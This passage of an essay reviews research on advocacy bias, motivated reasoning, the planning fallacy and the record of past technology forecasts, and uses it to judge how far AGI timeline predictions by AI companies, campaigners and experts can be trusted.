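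Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, got around this by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. They paid the experts to review the same offenders' files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size puts about 80% of the prosecution group above the defence group's average.

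That was the largest difference, and Murrie also cautions, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that not every expert gave biased scores. Some may have knowingly skewed their scores, since they thought one side of a real case was paying them. Still, a standard risk test leaves less room for opinion than a forecast of AGI does.

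Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested whether it matters when people learn which side they are on. Pairs of participants bargained over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from the driver of a car. Both participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and predicted how much a judge given the same material had awarded. Some pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony, and others afterwards.

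The two sides' predictions were further apart when people learned their roles before reading the evidence than when they learned them afterwards, even though everyone had a side by the time they made a prediction. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) puts the effect at about $25,500, or 0.93 standard deviations. Much of the bias therefore seems to arise while people read the evidence, and someone who studies a case before having a side is better protected against it.

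Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller. The effect on predictions of the judge's award was 0.39 standard deviations, less than half the original.

Spamann found that taking a side had a large effect on the predictions of people with legal training. Over six semesters, 391 law students took part in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading, as counsel for the government, counsel for the defendant or a justice. In most semesters they learned their role in class, read for 15 to 30 minutes and argued for ten. They then predicted the winner in an anonymous survey. About 50% of the government's lawyers predicted that their side would win, compared with 20% of the defendant's lawyers and 40% of the justices who predicted a government win.

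The students had little to gain from insisting that their side would win, so deliberate misstatement probably doesn't explain the 30-point gap. The gap could reflect a slight bias in every student, but Spamann notes that 70% of them could have been free of bias while the other 30% would have gone with their side whatever they read.

### Debaters and practising lawyers

Debating tournaments suit this kind of research because the organisers already assign sides at random. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions. In each round the debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes and filled in a questionnaire just before they spoke.

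Debaters estimated how likely it was that a factual statement that would help one side if true was in fact true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, the statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area. Debaters also estimated how likely teams arguing the same side were to win in most of the other rooms. The researchers left out each debater's own room to avoid measuring people's confidence in their own talent.

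The two sides' answers differed by 7.2 percentage points (0.26 standard deviations) on the facts and 5.9 points (0.23 standard deviations) on who would win. The debaters' own politics made a difference of 4.6 points on the facts. A side they had held for 15 minutes therefore affected their answers on the facts more than whether they leaned left or right, at least in a group where most people leaned left.

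Judges at the online tournaments, who had no side, answered the same factual questions. Their answers averaged 54.6, between 51.5 for one side and 60.5 for the other, so both sides seem to have moved away from a neutral view.

After the debaters had listened to the opposing arguments for an hour, the gap between the two sides on the facts had narrowed by about two points and the gap on who would win had widened by about one, but neither change was statistically significant. About 80% of the remaining gap on the facts persisted the next day. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on the facts, but just as much about which side would win.

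The gap in factual beliefs also varied widely between topics. It was more than three times the average on a motion about private military companies, but close to zero or slightly reversed on a few others. The average may therefore be a poor guide to how taking a side on AI policy would affect people's estimates.

Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, investigated how little advocacy it takes to change a person's judgment. In one of their ten experiments, some participants expected to defend a man accused of fraud in a simple game. Others learned the rules for the same role but knew they would never play. The future defenders had a higher opinion of the man's character than those who had only learned the rules, even though they had not yet defended him.

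Two of the experiments used 200 practising lawyers each. The lawyers imagined representing either a chemical company or a former employee in a dispute between the two, and then judged which of the employee's past acts reflected who he really was. Lawyers on his side gave more weight to his good acts than lawyers on the company's side did. The gap was roughly 0.7 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.4 in the second, where the lawyers could win money for correctly judging whether he had stolen trade secrets. But these were opinions about character, which nobody can check, and such opinions may shift more easily than forecasts.

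| Study | Participants | What they estimated | Effect of the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murrie and colleagues | 108 forensic experts | Risk scores for offenders | Up to 0.85 standard deviations |
| Babcock and colleagues | 94 bargainers | A judge's award | Gap 0.93 standard deviations wider when roles came first |
| Spamann | 391 law students | The winner of a case | 30 percentage points |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | 473 debaters | Facts, and the winning side | 7.2 and 5.9 percentage points (0.26 and 0.23 standard deviations) |
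| Melnikoff and Strohminger | 400 lawyers in two experiments | A man's character | About 0.7 and 0.4 standard deviations |

Schwardmann and colleagues calculated an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations for earlier laboratory studies, more than three times what they found for the debaters' beliefs. They suspect that journals prefer to publish large effects and that laboratory researchers pick topics on which people are easy to sway. Their own result is probably the best starting point for AI forecasts because they registered the design in advance, asked for probabilities, and studied people who were used to arguing both sides.

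### How a side changes what people believe

The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the standard account of motivated reasoning in a 1990 paper, "The Case for Motivated Reasoning". She argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would convince a neutral observer, and they adopt the conclusion only if they find one.

A lobbyist who opposes new AI laws and wonders whether AGI could arrive by 2032 might start by looking for reasons why it could not, such as failed past predictions or tasks that current systems do badly. A campaigner for a pause who asks the same question might start with the speed of recent progress. Both may collect only true facts and still end up with very different evidence.

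Schwardmann and colleagues measured this selective search by asking debaters how many arguments they had thought of for each side. After 15 minutes, the debaters had on average almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimated that this imbalance accounted for only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs, but 44% of the shift in beliefs about who would win.

Uneven standards of proof could explain some of the rest. The lobbyist accepts a study that suggests slow progress because it seems sensible, but reads one that suggests fast progress more closely and finds a weakness, since nearly every study has one. The lobbyist then weighs the remaining evidence as if the search had been fair.

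Arguments people have made for a side may also come to mind more easily later. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of an auditor who persuades a client to keep her firm by arguing that she can help the client succeed. When she later reports on whether the client is likely to stay in business, the same arguments will probably influence her.

Taking a side can shift people's estimates only as far as they can justify. A lobbyist who has watched AI systems improve for years may be able to justify a date of 2045 but not a date of 2200. Ambiguous evidence leaves more room for bias. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, asked 1,116 people to identify visual patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. People were less accurate at identifying the threatening patterns, and this bias grew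 as the images became more ambiguous.

Extra information can also loosen the limit. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people negotiate a simulated labour dispute. Background information about the dispute made each side's idea of a fair outcome more biased, perhaps because it gave both sides more facts to choose from. People forecasting AI timelines also have a lot of information to choose from, including benchmark scores, investment figures and theories of intelligence, and no agreed way to combine it.

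Some of the bias may not require a continuing motive. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" because earlier experiments found that the bias persists after people give up the role and no longer have any reason to favour their side. A forecaster who leaves an AI company or a campaign may therefore keep the biased estimates they formed there.

This may also be why simple warnings do so little, since a reminder doesn't supply the arguments that people have failed to look for. In two semesters, Spamann reminded a random half of the students that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The gap between the sides was 26 points among students who saw the reminder and 31 points among others who had learned their role in class, though the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit. When Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) had bargainers write down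 the weaknesses of their own case, the bias disappeared, according to Spamann's summary.

### Disliking the remedy

People can also take a side without having to argue for it, because they dislike what solving a problem would require. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University called this solution aversion in a 2014 paper. In one of their experiments, participants read a forecast that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about government regulation agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who read about a free-market remedy. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

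The effect also appeared on the left. In another of Campbell and Kay's experiments, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how common violent break-ins were if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

Campbell and Kay's climate experiment is closer to the AI case than the courtroom experiments are, because it concerns a forecast decades ahead and a policy that people care about. It suggests that someone who strongly dislikes licensing could find it less believable that AGI will arrive by 2030 when they hear that governments must therefore license large models. The same person might accept the date more readily from an executive who uses it to ask for faster permits for data centres.

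AI timelines differ from the climate example in that a remedy such as a pause could delay AGI if governments adopted it. A forecaster who expects a pause therefore has a good reason to give a later date. Solution aversion is a better explanation when the date depends on how much the forecaster likes the policy rather than on how likely the policy is.

### The dispute over wishful thinking

Desirability bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for advocacy bias. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu reported a series of failed attempts to produce it in their 1995 paper "The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect". In several experiments, people looked at a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the chance of drawing one of the colours. Their estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money than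 when it would lose them money.

In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed the experiments on whether wanting an outcome makes people more likely to expect it. Their meta-analysis covered only studies in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was and participants could not influence it. Much of the support for the effect came from one design, in which people predict whether a marked card will be drawn and win or lose money if it is. They predicted the marked card more often when drawing it would win them money.

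In *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (2009), Krizan and Windschitl emphasised that desire affects yes-or-no predictions differently from judgements of probability. Someone who has to predict whether a card will come up, and thinks the chance is even, may as well guess the outcome they want. Their estimate of the odds can stay accurate. Something similar could happen when an interviewer asks for the year AGI will arrive, because many years are plausible and the forecaster has to pick one. This is another reason to ask for probabilities at several dates.

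Stronger evidence for wishful thinking comes from American football. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) collected predictions from fans throughout a season and found that they were too optimistic about their favourite teams. The optimism was as strong after four months as after four weeks, despite the results the fans had seen in between. The researchers did not assign fans to teams, but they used differences in preferences and fixtures to separate the effect of desire from other causes.

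Krizan and Windschitl discuss both wishful thinking and the possibility that wanting an outcome makes people expect it less. Someone who badly wants good news may lower their expectations to prepare for disappointment.

Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024), in *Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible*, proposed that people treat their own feelings as evidence. If so, two groups with the same starting beliefs but opposite goals have different feelings about the same facts, and can reach opposite conclusions without reasoning incorrectly. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, fully reproduced the results of the first two of the five experiments after rewriting some of the code. They only partly reproduced two others, and the data for the remaining one were missing. Because they reanalysed existing data, they checked the calculations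 but did not run a new test of the theory.

Wanting an outcome and arguing for a position can bias an AI forecast in opposite directions. Wishful thinking would push a worried safety campaigner's AGI date later, while advocacy bias would push it earlier. Both would push the date earlier for an executive who hopes to build AGI soon and has to convince investors that it will happen. The evidence for advocacy bias is stronger, so a forecaster's fear of AGI is little protection against a bias toward early dates.

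### How far the results apply to AGI

Most of these experiments used questions that already had an answer or soon would. A forecast for 2045 may not be checked during the forecaster's career, which could make the bias worse. Batmanov and Grigoryeva, working with the Institute for Replication, reproduced the results of an experiment in which people estimated how well they had performed compared with others. Participants interpreted new information optimistically if they expected never to learn their true rank, and neutrally if they were about to learn it. The football fans, however, learned the results every week and stayed just as optimistic.

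AI forecasters are also more attached to their side than students who were given theirs half an hour earlier. They may have spent years defending it, and their salaries and friendships may depend on it, so its effect on their estimates could be larger. But an assigned side often conflicts with what a person already believes, which leaves room for their estimate to shift. Someone who joined a pause campaign because they expected AGI by 2030 already had a date that suited the campaign, so joining left less room for a shift.

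If people on opposite sides of AI policy differed as much as the debaters did on facts, their probabilities for AGI by a given year would be about seven percentage points apart. In the LEAP experts' forecast, which assumes that AGI arrives this century, the probability rises by a little over two points a year between 2039 and 2050, so a seven-point difference corresponds to about three years.

Advocacy bias would have to be more than five times as strong as it was among the debaters to produce, on its own, the 17-year gap between the safety leaders' median and the LEAP experts'. The largest effect among the forensic experts was about three times as strong as the effect among the debaters, which would correspond to roughly ten years. The conversion is crude, and years of commitment might have a larger effect than these experiments could measure, but most of a 17-year gap probably needs another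 explanation, such as selection or different evidence.

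## Why people forecast their own projects too early

Participants in the advocacy experiments were given a side in somebody else's dispute. But the head of an AI company who says that AGI will arrive by 2028 is partly forecasting the company's own work, and people tend to forecast their own work too early even when they have nobody to persuade.

The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that one's own project will finish sooner than similar projects usually do. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) traced it to the information people use. People mostly take an inside view of their own projects, thinking about the parts of the task and the difficulties of each, even when they know that earlier projects ran late. Someone taking an outside view would ask how long similar projects usually last.

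The inside view produces early dates because a plan can go wrong in many ways, each of them unlikely. Builders finish on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If ten independent problems could delay them, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the builders will probably hit at least one. People who allow extra time for this usually allow too little, because they start from the original date and stay close to it.

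People who are intensely involved in a project see it as unique, so the record of other projects seems irrelevant to them. AI executives see new systems early, which may also tempt them to ignore how earlier projects went.

### Student theses

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honours theses. The students also predicted when they would submit in the best case and in the worst case.

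| Prediction | Average days predicted | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The theses took 55.5 days on average, a week longer than the worst-case prediction, though a difference that small could be due to chance. The average leaves out four students who had not finished two semesters later.

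The predictions were too early, but they were still a good guide to which students would finish first. Their correlation with the actual times was 0.77, so students who expected to finish late generally finished later than the others.

The students do not seem to have been trying to impress anyone. In a second experiment, on everyday tasks, the researchers told some students that their predictions would be compared with the results, and those students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, the students were 74% certain that they would finish their academic projects by the date they gave, and 37% did. When other students thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% were about possible obstacles and 1% were about past problems.

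People are less optimistic about other people's projects than about their own. In the last two experiments, students predicted that they would finish a computer assignment in 5.5 days but took 6.8. Observers who read a student's prediction, along with the student's plans, past record or both, expected the work to take 8.5 days. The observers were more likely than the students to think about past performance and possible obstacles, but they were no more accurate, since they overestimated the time by 1.7 days and the students underestimated it by only 1.3.

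Much as in the experiment, the heads of AI companies are predicting their own work, while the LEAP panel is mostly predicting other people's. The experiment gives a reason to expect the company heads' dates to be too early, but it doesn't show that the panel's later dates are right.

Students who only recalled how past assignments had gone were still too optimistic about when they would finish. Other students also had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and describe how that might happen. Their average bias fell to almost nothing, but their predictions were still off by about two days because some were now too late instead of too early.

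### A reason to finish early

The students had no particular interest in giving an early date, but in a 1997 paper Buehler, Griffin and Heather MacDonald studied people who did. Taxpayers who expected a refund were more optimistic about when they would file their returns than those who did not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the researchers also found that offering people money to finish a laboratory task quickly made their predictions more optimistic.

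A reward for speed can also make people work faster, in which case an earlier prediction is partly justified. In a master's thesis, *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*, MacDonald (1995) had people solve two timed rounds of anagrams and predict their time for a third. In the second of two experiments, those who could win a prize for speed predicted shorter times and finished sooner. They were more likely than others to discount their earlier times and expect to improve.

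Experiments on rewarding people for accurate forecasts have had mixed results. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people underestimate how long a task will take because they enjoy expecting it to be easy, and it cites experiments in which paying for accuracy reduced this bias. In MacDonald's first experiment, a prize for accuracy increased the bias, largely because people took longer over the anagrams, but the second experiment did not repeat that result.

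An AI company that needs to impress investors has a reason to predict an early date and to work fast. This incentive probably biases its forecast, but the forecast may also be early partly because the company will finish sooner.

### Optimism or lying in public works

Large construction projects have the same problem, with more money at stake and stronger reasons to mislead. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion, using the estimates decision makers had when they chose to build. Actual costs were higher in 86% of the projects and exceeded the estimates by 28% on average. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

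A 2005 study by the same three researchers found that new railways carried, on average, about half the passengers forecast, while new roads carried nearly 10% more traffic than forecast. Rail promoters had therefore tended to understate costs and overstate use, and both errors made their projects look better.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that lying was the best explanation for the cost overruns. Honest mistakes should make some estimates too high and others too low, but most were too low. Forecasters should also learn from experience, but the overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. The researchers suggested, though they called this speculation, that roads did better because most American highway money is distributed by formula, so road planners have less need to make a project look cheap.

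The best direct evidence comes from the planning scholar Martin Wachs, who interviewed people involved in American transit projects. Planners, engineers and economists told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost estimates and raised the passenger estimates for a project that a local politician wanted. Wachs studied only a few projects and acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues admitted they had no final proof either, since they had not asked the forecasters in their much larger sample about their intentions.

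In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than expected, yet they remained confident in their next predictions. If people can know their own record and still ignore it, 70 years of overruns could have come from honest forecasts. This weakens the argument that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes.

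Choosing projects by their estimated cost could also produce overruns without bias or lying, as the transport economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau argued in 2013. Suppose 100 projects would each cost £100 million, and honest planners estimate half of them at £80 million and half at £120 million. If the government builds only the 50 with the lower estimates, each overruns by 25%, even though the estimates for all 100 were right on average.

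Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the 2002 study's methods in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018) and called "error or lie" a false choice that ignores how governments procure large projects. Flyvbjerg and a larger group replied that the critics had made 14 serious statistical errors. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui then argued in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* (2019) that the evidence for the planning fallacy in such projects came from flaws in the research methods. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues answered in *On de-bunking "Fake News" in the post-truth era* (2019) that their critics had quietly corrected one error and ignored the other 13.

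The corrected error concerned the standard deviation, which is a poor measure of risk when a few projects overrun enormously. Flyvbjerg's side was right about that, but a mistake in a critic's statistics doesn't show that planners lied. Flyvbjerg also changed his emphasis. A later article by Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester, quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2021), gives the root cause of overruns as planners' habit of underestimating things such as schedules, geology and complexity. This explanation is much closer to optimism, which the 2002 study had rejected as a main cause. We can tell from the records that official estimates were usually too low, but not how often the planners knew it.

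The Channel Tunnel is closer to the AI case because a private company was raising money. In 1987 Eurotunnel told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but the tunnel cost about twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the company's figure as a best possible outcome that investors mistook for an average one. An AI executive who tells investors that AGI could arrive "as early as" 2027 may lead them to make the same mistake.

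### Reference class forecasting

Whether planners are lying or optimistic, a reader can correct their estimates in the same way, by using the record of similar projects. Kahneman and Tversky set out the method in five steps:

1. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar to the present one.
2. Find out how those cases turned out, including the average and the spread.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the present case.
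4. Judge how well such estimates have predicted results, for example by their correlation with past outcomes.
5. Move the estimate toward the class average, and move it further if the correlation is low.

The last step can be written as:

corrected estimate = class average + correlation × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Suppose similar projects take 12 months on average, a manager expects this one to take 6, and the correlation between forecast and actual durations is 0.5. The corrected estimate is 12 + 0.5 × (6 − 12) = 9 months. If the correlation were zero, the estimate would be 12 months, however good the manager's reasons sounded.

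Choosing the reference class is the hard part, because a broad class supplies more data but includes projects that have little in common with the present one. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that it can help to predict the percentage by which a project will exceed its budget. A tram and a bridge have very different costs, but their planners may underestimate those costs by a similar percentage.

The British government adopted a version of this in 2004, in guidance that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI prepared for the Department for Transport. The guidance gives an "uplift", a percentage to add to the promoter's estimate. In the rail reference class, half of the projects overran by 40% or less, and 80% overran by 57% or less. An early use was a planned tram line in Edinburgh with a basic estimate of £255 million:

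- for a 50% chance of staying within budget: £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million
- for an 80% chance: £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million

The promoters had already added about 25% for surprises to reach £320 million, but that was still less than they needed for an even chance of staying within budget. Edinburgh opened a shortened tram route in 2014 at a cost of £776 million. The comparison is rough because prices had risen and the plans had changed, but £400 million does not look too cautious.

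An uplift calculated from one class of projects can be wrong for another. The Project Management Institute's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a set of projects that showed little or no planning fallacy in either cost or duration. Adding 57% to those estimates would have made them much less accurate.

### AI companies' dated goals

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced two internal goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that the company might totally fail to meet them. A goal like this isn't necessarily a forecast. Managers may choose a date they have only a one in three chance of meeting because it makes people work faster, so missing it doesn't necessarily mean they misjudged anything.

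By December 2026, the target date for the intern had passed and the target date for the researcher was 15 months away. Altman's announcement included no test for either. AI agents could already write code, run experiments and report the results, which is much of what a research intern does, so the intern goal looks met on a loose reading. On a stricter reading, OpenAI's researchers would have to prefer the system to a capable human intern for whole projects, which an outsider couldn't judge without evidence from inside the company.

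Vague goals make forecasts hard to check. As transport researchers know well, promoters whose projects run over budget often say that the project changed, so it is unfair to compare the final cost with the first estimate. AI companies could make the same argument about an "automated researcher" if they don't define the term until the forecast date arrives.

When Altman announced the March 2028 goal, it was 29 months away. If OpenAI overran by 64%, as the students did on their theses, the automated researcher would take about 47 months and arrive in autumn 2029. The Sydney Opera House, a famous planning disaster, took 16 years instead of the roughly six its planners expected. A proportional overrun would move the automated researcher to early 2032.

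These dates give a sense of scale but are not forecasts, because neither students nor opera houses are a good reference class for an AI company. Even an overrun as bad as Sydney's would add only four years, so the planning fallacy alone probably can't explain the two-decade gap between company leaders' forecasts and those of the LEAP experts.

A better reference class would contain AI companies' past goals, including abandoned ones, with the date of each announcement, the stated deadline and the result. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people, but it broke up the team responsible less than a year later. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but the trip didn't happen by then. These two well-known failures are not a fair sample, though, because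 people remember missed goals better than goals met on time.

OpenAI's abandoned goal was for safety research, which is as prone to the planning fallacy as building AI. A campaigner's plan to get governments to sign a treaty within two years is just as prone to it. Someone who adds years to the developers' dates but accepts the dates for safety work and treaties will overestimate the time left to prepare.

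### Forecasts that are not plans

A forecast for a whole field is different from a plan for one's own task. An economist who predicts AGI by 2035 does not have to build it and has no list of tasks to be optimistic about. Extending a trend in past AI progress is already a form of outside view. AI systems have reached some milestones years earlier than experts forecast, so adding a delay to every AI timeline would make some of them less accurate.

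Company leaders often mix their company's plans with forecasts for the whole field. A reader can separate the two by asking whether the predicted date would change if that company stopped work. If a rival would reach the milestone at about the same time, the forecast depends less on that company's schedule.

Competition also makes it more likely that somebody meets an early date. Suppose five companies each plan to build AGI by 2030, and each has a 20% chance of success. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A forecast of AGI by 2030 would then probably be right, even though at least four of the companies would probably miss the date. The true probability would be lower because the companies face many of the same technical obstacles and compete for the same chips. If they all succeeded or failed together, it would be 20%.

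Kahneman and Tversky also recognised that some questions have almost no reference class, such as when researchers would find an effective cure for leukaemia. AGI is similar because nobody has built it, so a reader has to look at how forecasts of other new technologies turned out.

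## How forecasts by a technology's supporters and opponents turned out

The best-known technology forecasts are the ones that failed badly, such as the 1954 promise of electricity too cheap to meter. They are a poor sample, because people remember misses better than successes. Someone can find plenty of examples to argue either that enthusiasts always name dates too early or that sceptics always name them too late. Several researchers have avoided this problem by collecting old forecasts in bulk and checking what happened.

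### What large samples show

*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) compared the answers of different kinds of experts in two Delphi surveys, in Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions at least twice, seeing a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were more optimistic about it than people who rated theirs lower. Among those who rated themselves highest, experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Tichy argues that these experts were optimistic because they were involved in the work and underestimated how hard it is to turn an invention into something people use.

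Many of the innovations were still years off when Tichy wrote, so the study mostly compares experts with each other and can't show that the academics were right. The optimism was also stronger for organisational changes and for the least pioneering innovations, so it may be weaker for something as new as AGI.

The largest comparison of forecasts with outcomes began as a project for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts first checked 310 forecasts. When they later expanded the project, they extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them.

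*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if its error was no more than 30% of the predicted wait. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rates as 38 to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones.

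Fye and colleagues tested nine features of the forecasts, and only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, predicted dates most accurately. Experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually. By that finding, an AI expert's belief that AGI will arrive deserves more weight than the year the expert names.

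None of the nine features was whether the forecaster stood to gain. The closest was the type of publication, which made no significant difference. But Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to predict too long a wait as too short a one, and a general pressure toward early dates should have produced more errors on the early side. (If this comparison left out events that never happened, it would understate how often people were too early.)

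Kott and Perconti themselves found much higher accuracy, even though the forecasts they studied looked 20 to 30 years ahead. They took 81 predictions about ground warfare technology, nearly all for 2020, from five sources published around the 1990s, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army scored the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76.

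The scoring probably explains much of the contrast with 14%. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if any developed country had a fully tested system, a commercial product or an experimental version in use by 2020. A forecast succeeded even if the technology had arrived in 2005, so their method could not detect forecasts that were too late. It also ignored important technologies that nobody had predicted. Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director, and they concluded that long-term forecasts are accurate enough to guide investment in long-term research. Because that conclusion suited their employer, there is reason to check the scoring rule, though this does not justify discarding the scores.

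Since 1971, Japan's government has surveyed experts about the next 30 years of technology. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least partly. The assessors did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, but the experts predicted some advances too early and others too late. In the 1992 survey, they expected an HIV vaccine by 2003, and researchers still don't have one. In the sixth survey, they predicted that scientists would be able to clone farm animals from body cells in 2015. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered.

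The surveys did not clearly improve over time. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports that the share of topics fully realised after about 20 years fell from 28% for the first survey to 10% for the fifth. However, the later surveys included more basic science, which may have made their topics harder.

People seem to forecast computing better than most other technologies. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000. Fewer than half had arrived by then, compared with about 80% of those in computing and communication. Albright attributed the higher rate to steady trends in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967. Kott and Perconti's average accuracy score was 0.87 for information technology and 0.65 for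 weapons, protection and vehicles. In Japan, forecasts about information technology were often fully realised, while those about energy and transport had low success rates.

| Review | Forecasts checked | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 310, later 1,055 in the wider project | The event happened within 30% of the predicted wait | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
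| Kott and Perconti | 81 | The technology existed somewhere by 2020 | 0.76 on average, with partial credit |
| Albright | 100 | The innovation arrived by 2000 | Under 50%, but about 80% in computing and communication |
| Yokoo | About 4,300 topics | At least partly realised, at any date before the check | About 70% |

The rates in the table are not comparable. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for a charitable foundation, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at several of these reviews and found it hard to learn much from them. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so someone who was right half the time could have been well calibrated or badly overconfident. A forecaster can also get a high score by making only safe predictions. Many of the old forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 said that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000,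 and it is unclear whether a chess computer would count.

### Nuclear power, fusion and driverless cars

Individual cases are less representative than these samples, but they show who made a forecast and what that person wanted. Lewis Strauss, who promised the cheap electricity, chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had the job of promoting nuclear power. He told science writers in 1954 that their children would enjoy such electricity in their homes. Historians disagree about whether he meant ordinary reactors or fusion. Reactor costs rose, and the Congressional Budget Office later calculated that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost an average of about three times their original estimates. In the early 1970s the commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country had about 100.

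The physicist Amory Lovins, who opposed nuclear power and favored efficiency and small-scale renewable energy, did much better on a related question. In 1976 he described a future in which the United States used about 95 quadrillion British thermal units of energy in 2000. The actual figure was about 99, far below what the official forecasts of the time implied. His figure for small-scale renewables also helped his argument, but it was far too high. He had them supplying about a third of that energy, and they supplied a few percent at most.

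In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy programme, predicted at a United Nations conference that scientists would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Seventy years later no fusion plant was supplying a grid. On a generous reading, the prediction came true 47 years late, in December 2022, when a laboratory in California got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel.

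American officials were more careful in a 1976 plan for fusion research. They thought a demonstration power plant could be running by 1990 with the largest budget that researchers could usefully spend, by 2005 with a moderate one, and never if funding stayed flat. Funding later fell below even that. The early dates helped the case for a bigger budget, but Congress never provided one, so nobody knows whether they were wrong.

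Arthur D. Little's *Take off or trough?* reports that carmakers including General Motors and Volkswagen predicted in 2016 that driverless cars would be available by 2020. The carmakers needed to convince investors that technology companies would not take over their business. In October 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix. The prediction therefore came true only for passengers in a few suburbs, and people still could not buy a driverless car.

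Sceptics made mistakes about driving too. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used turning left across traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. Six years later Google revealed that its test cars had driven 140,000 miles, with people on board to take over if necessary. Levy and Murnane had nothing obvious to gain from their scepticism.

### Early AI and the Japanese threat

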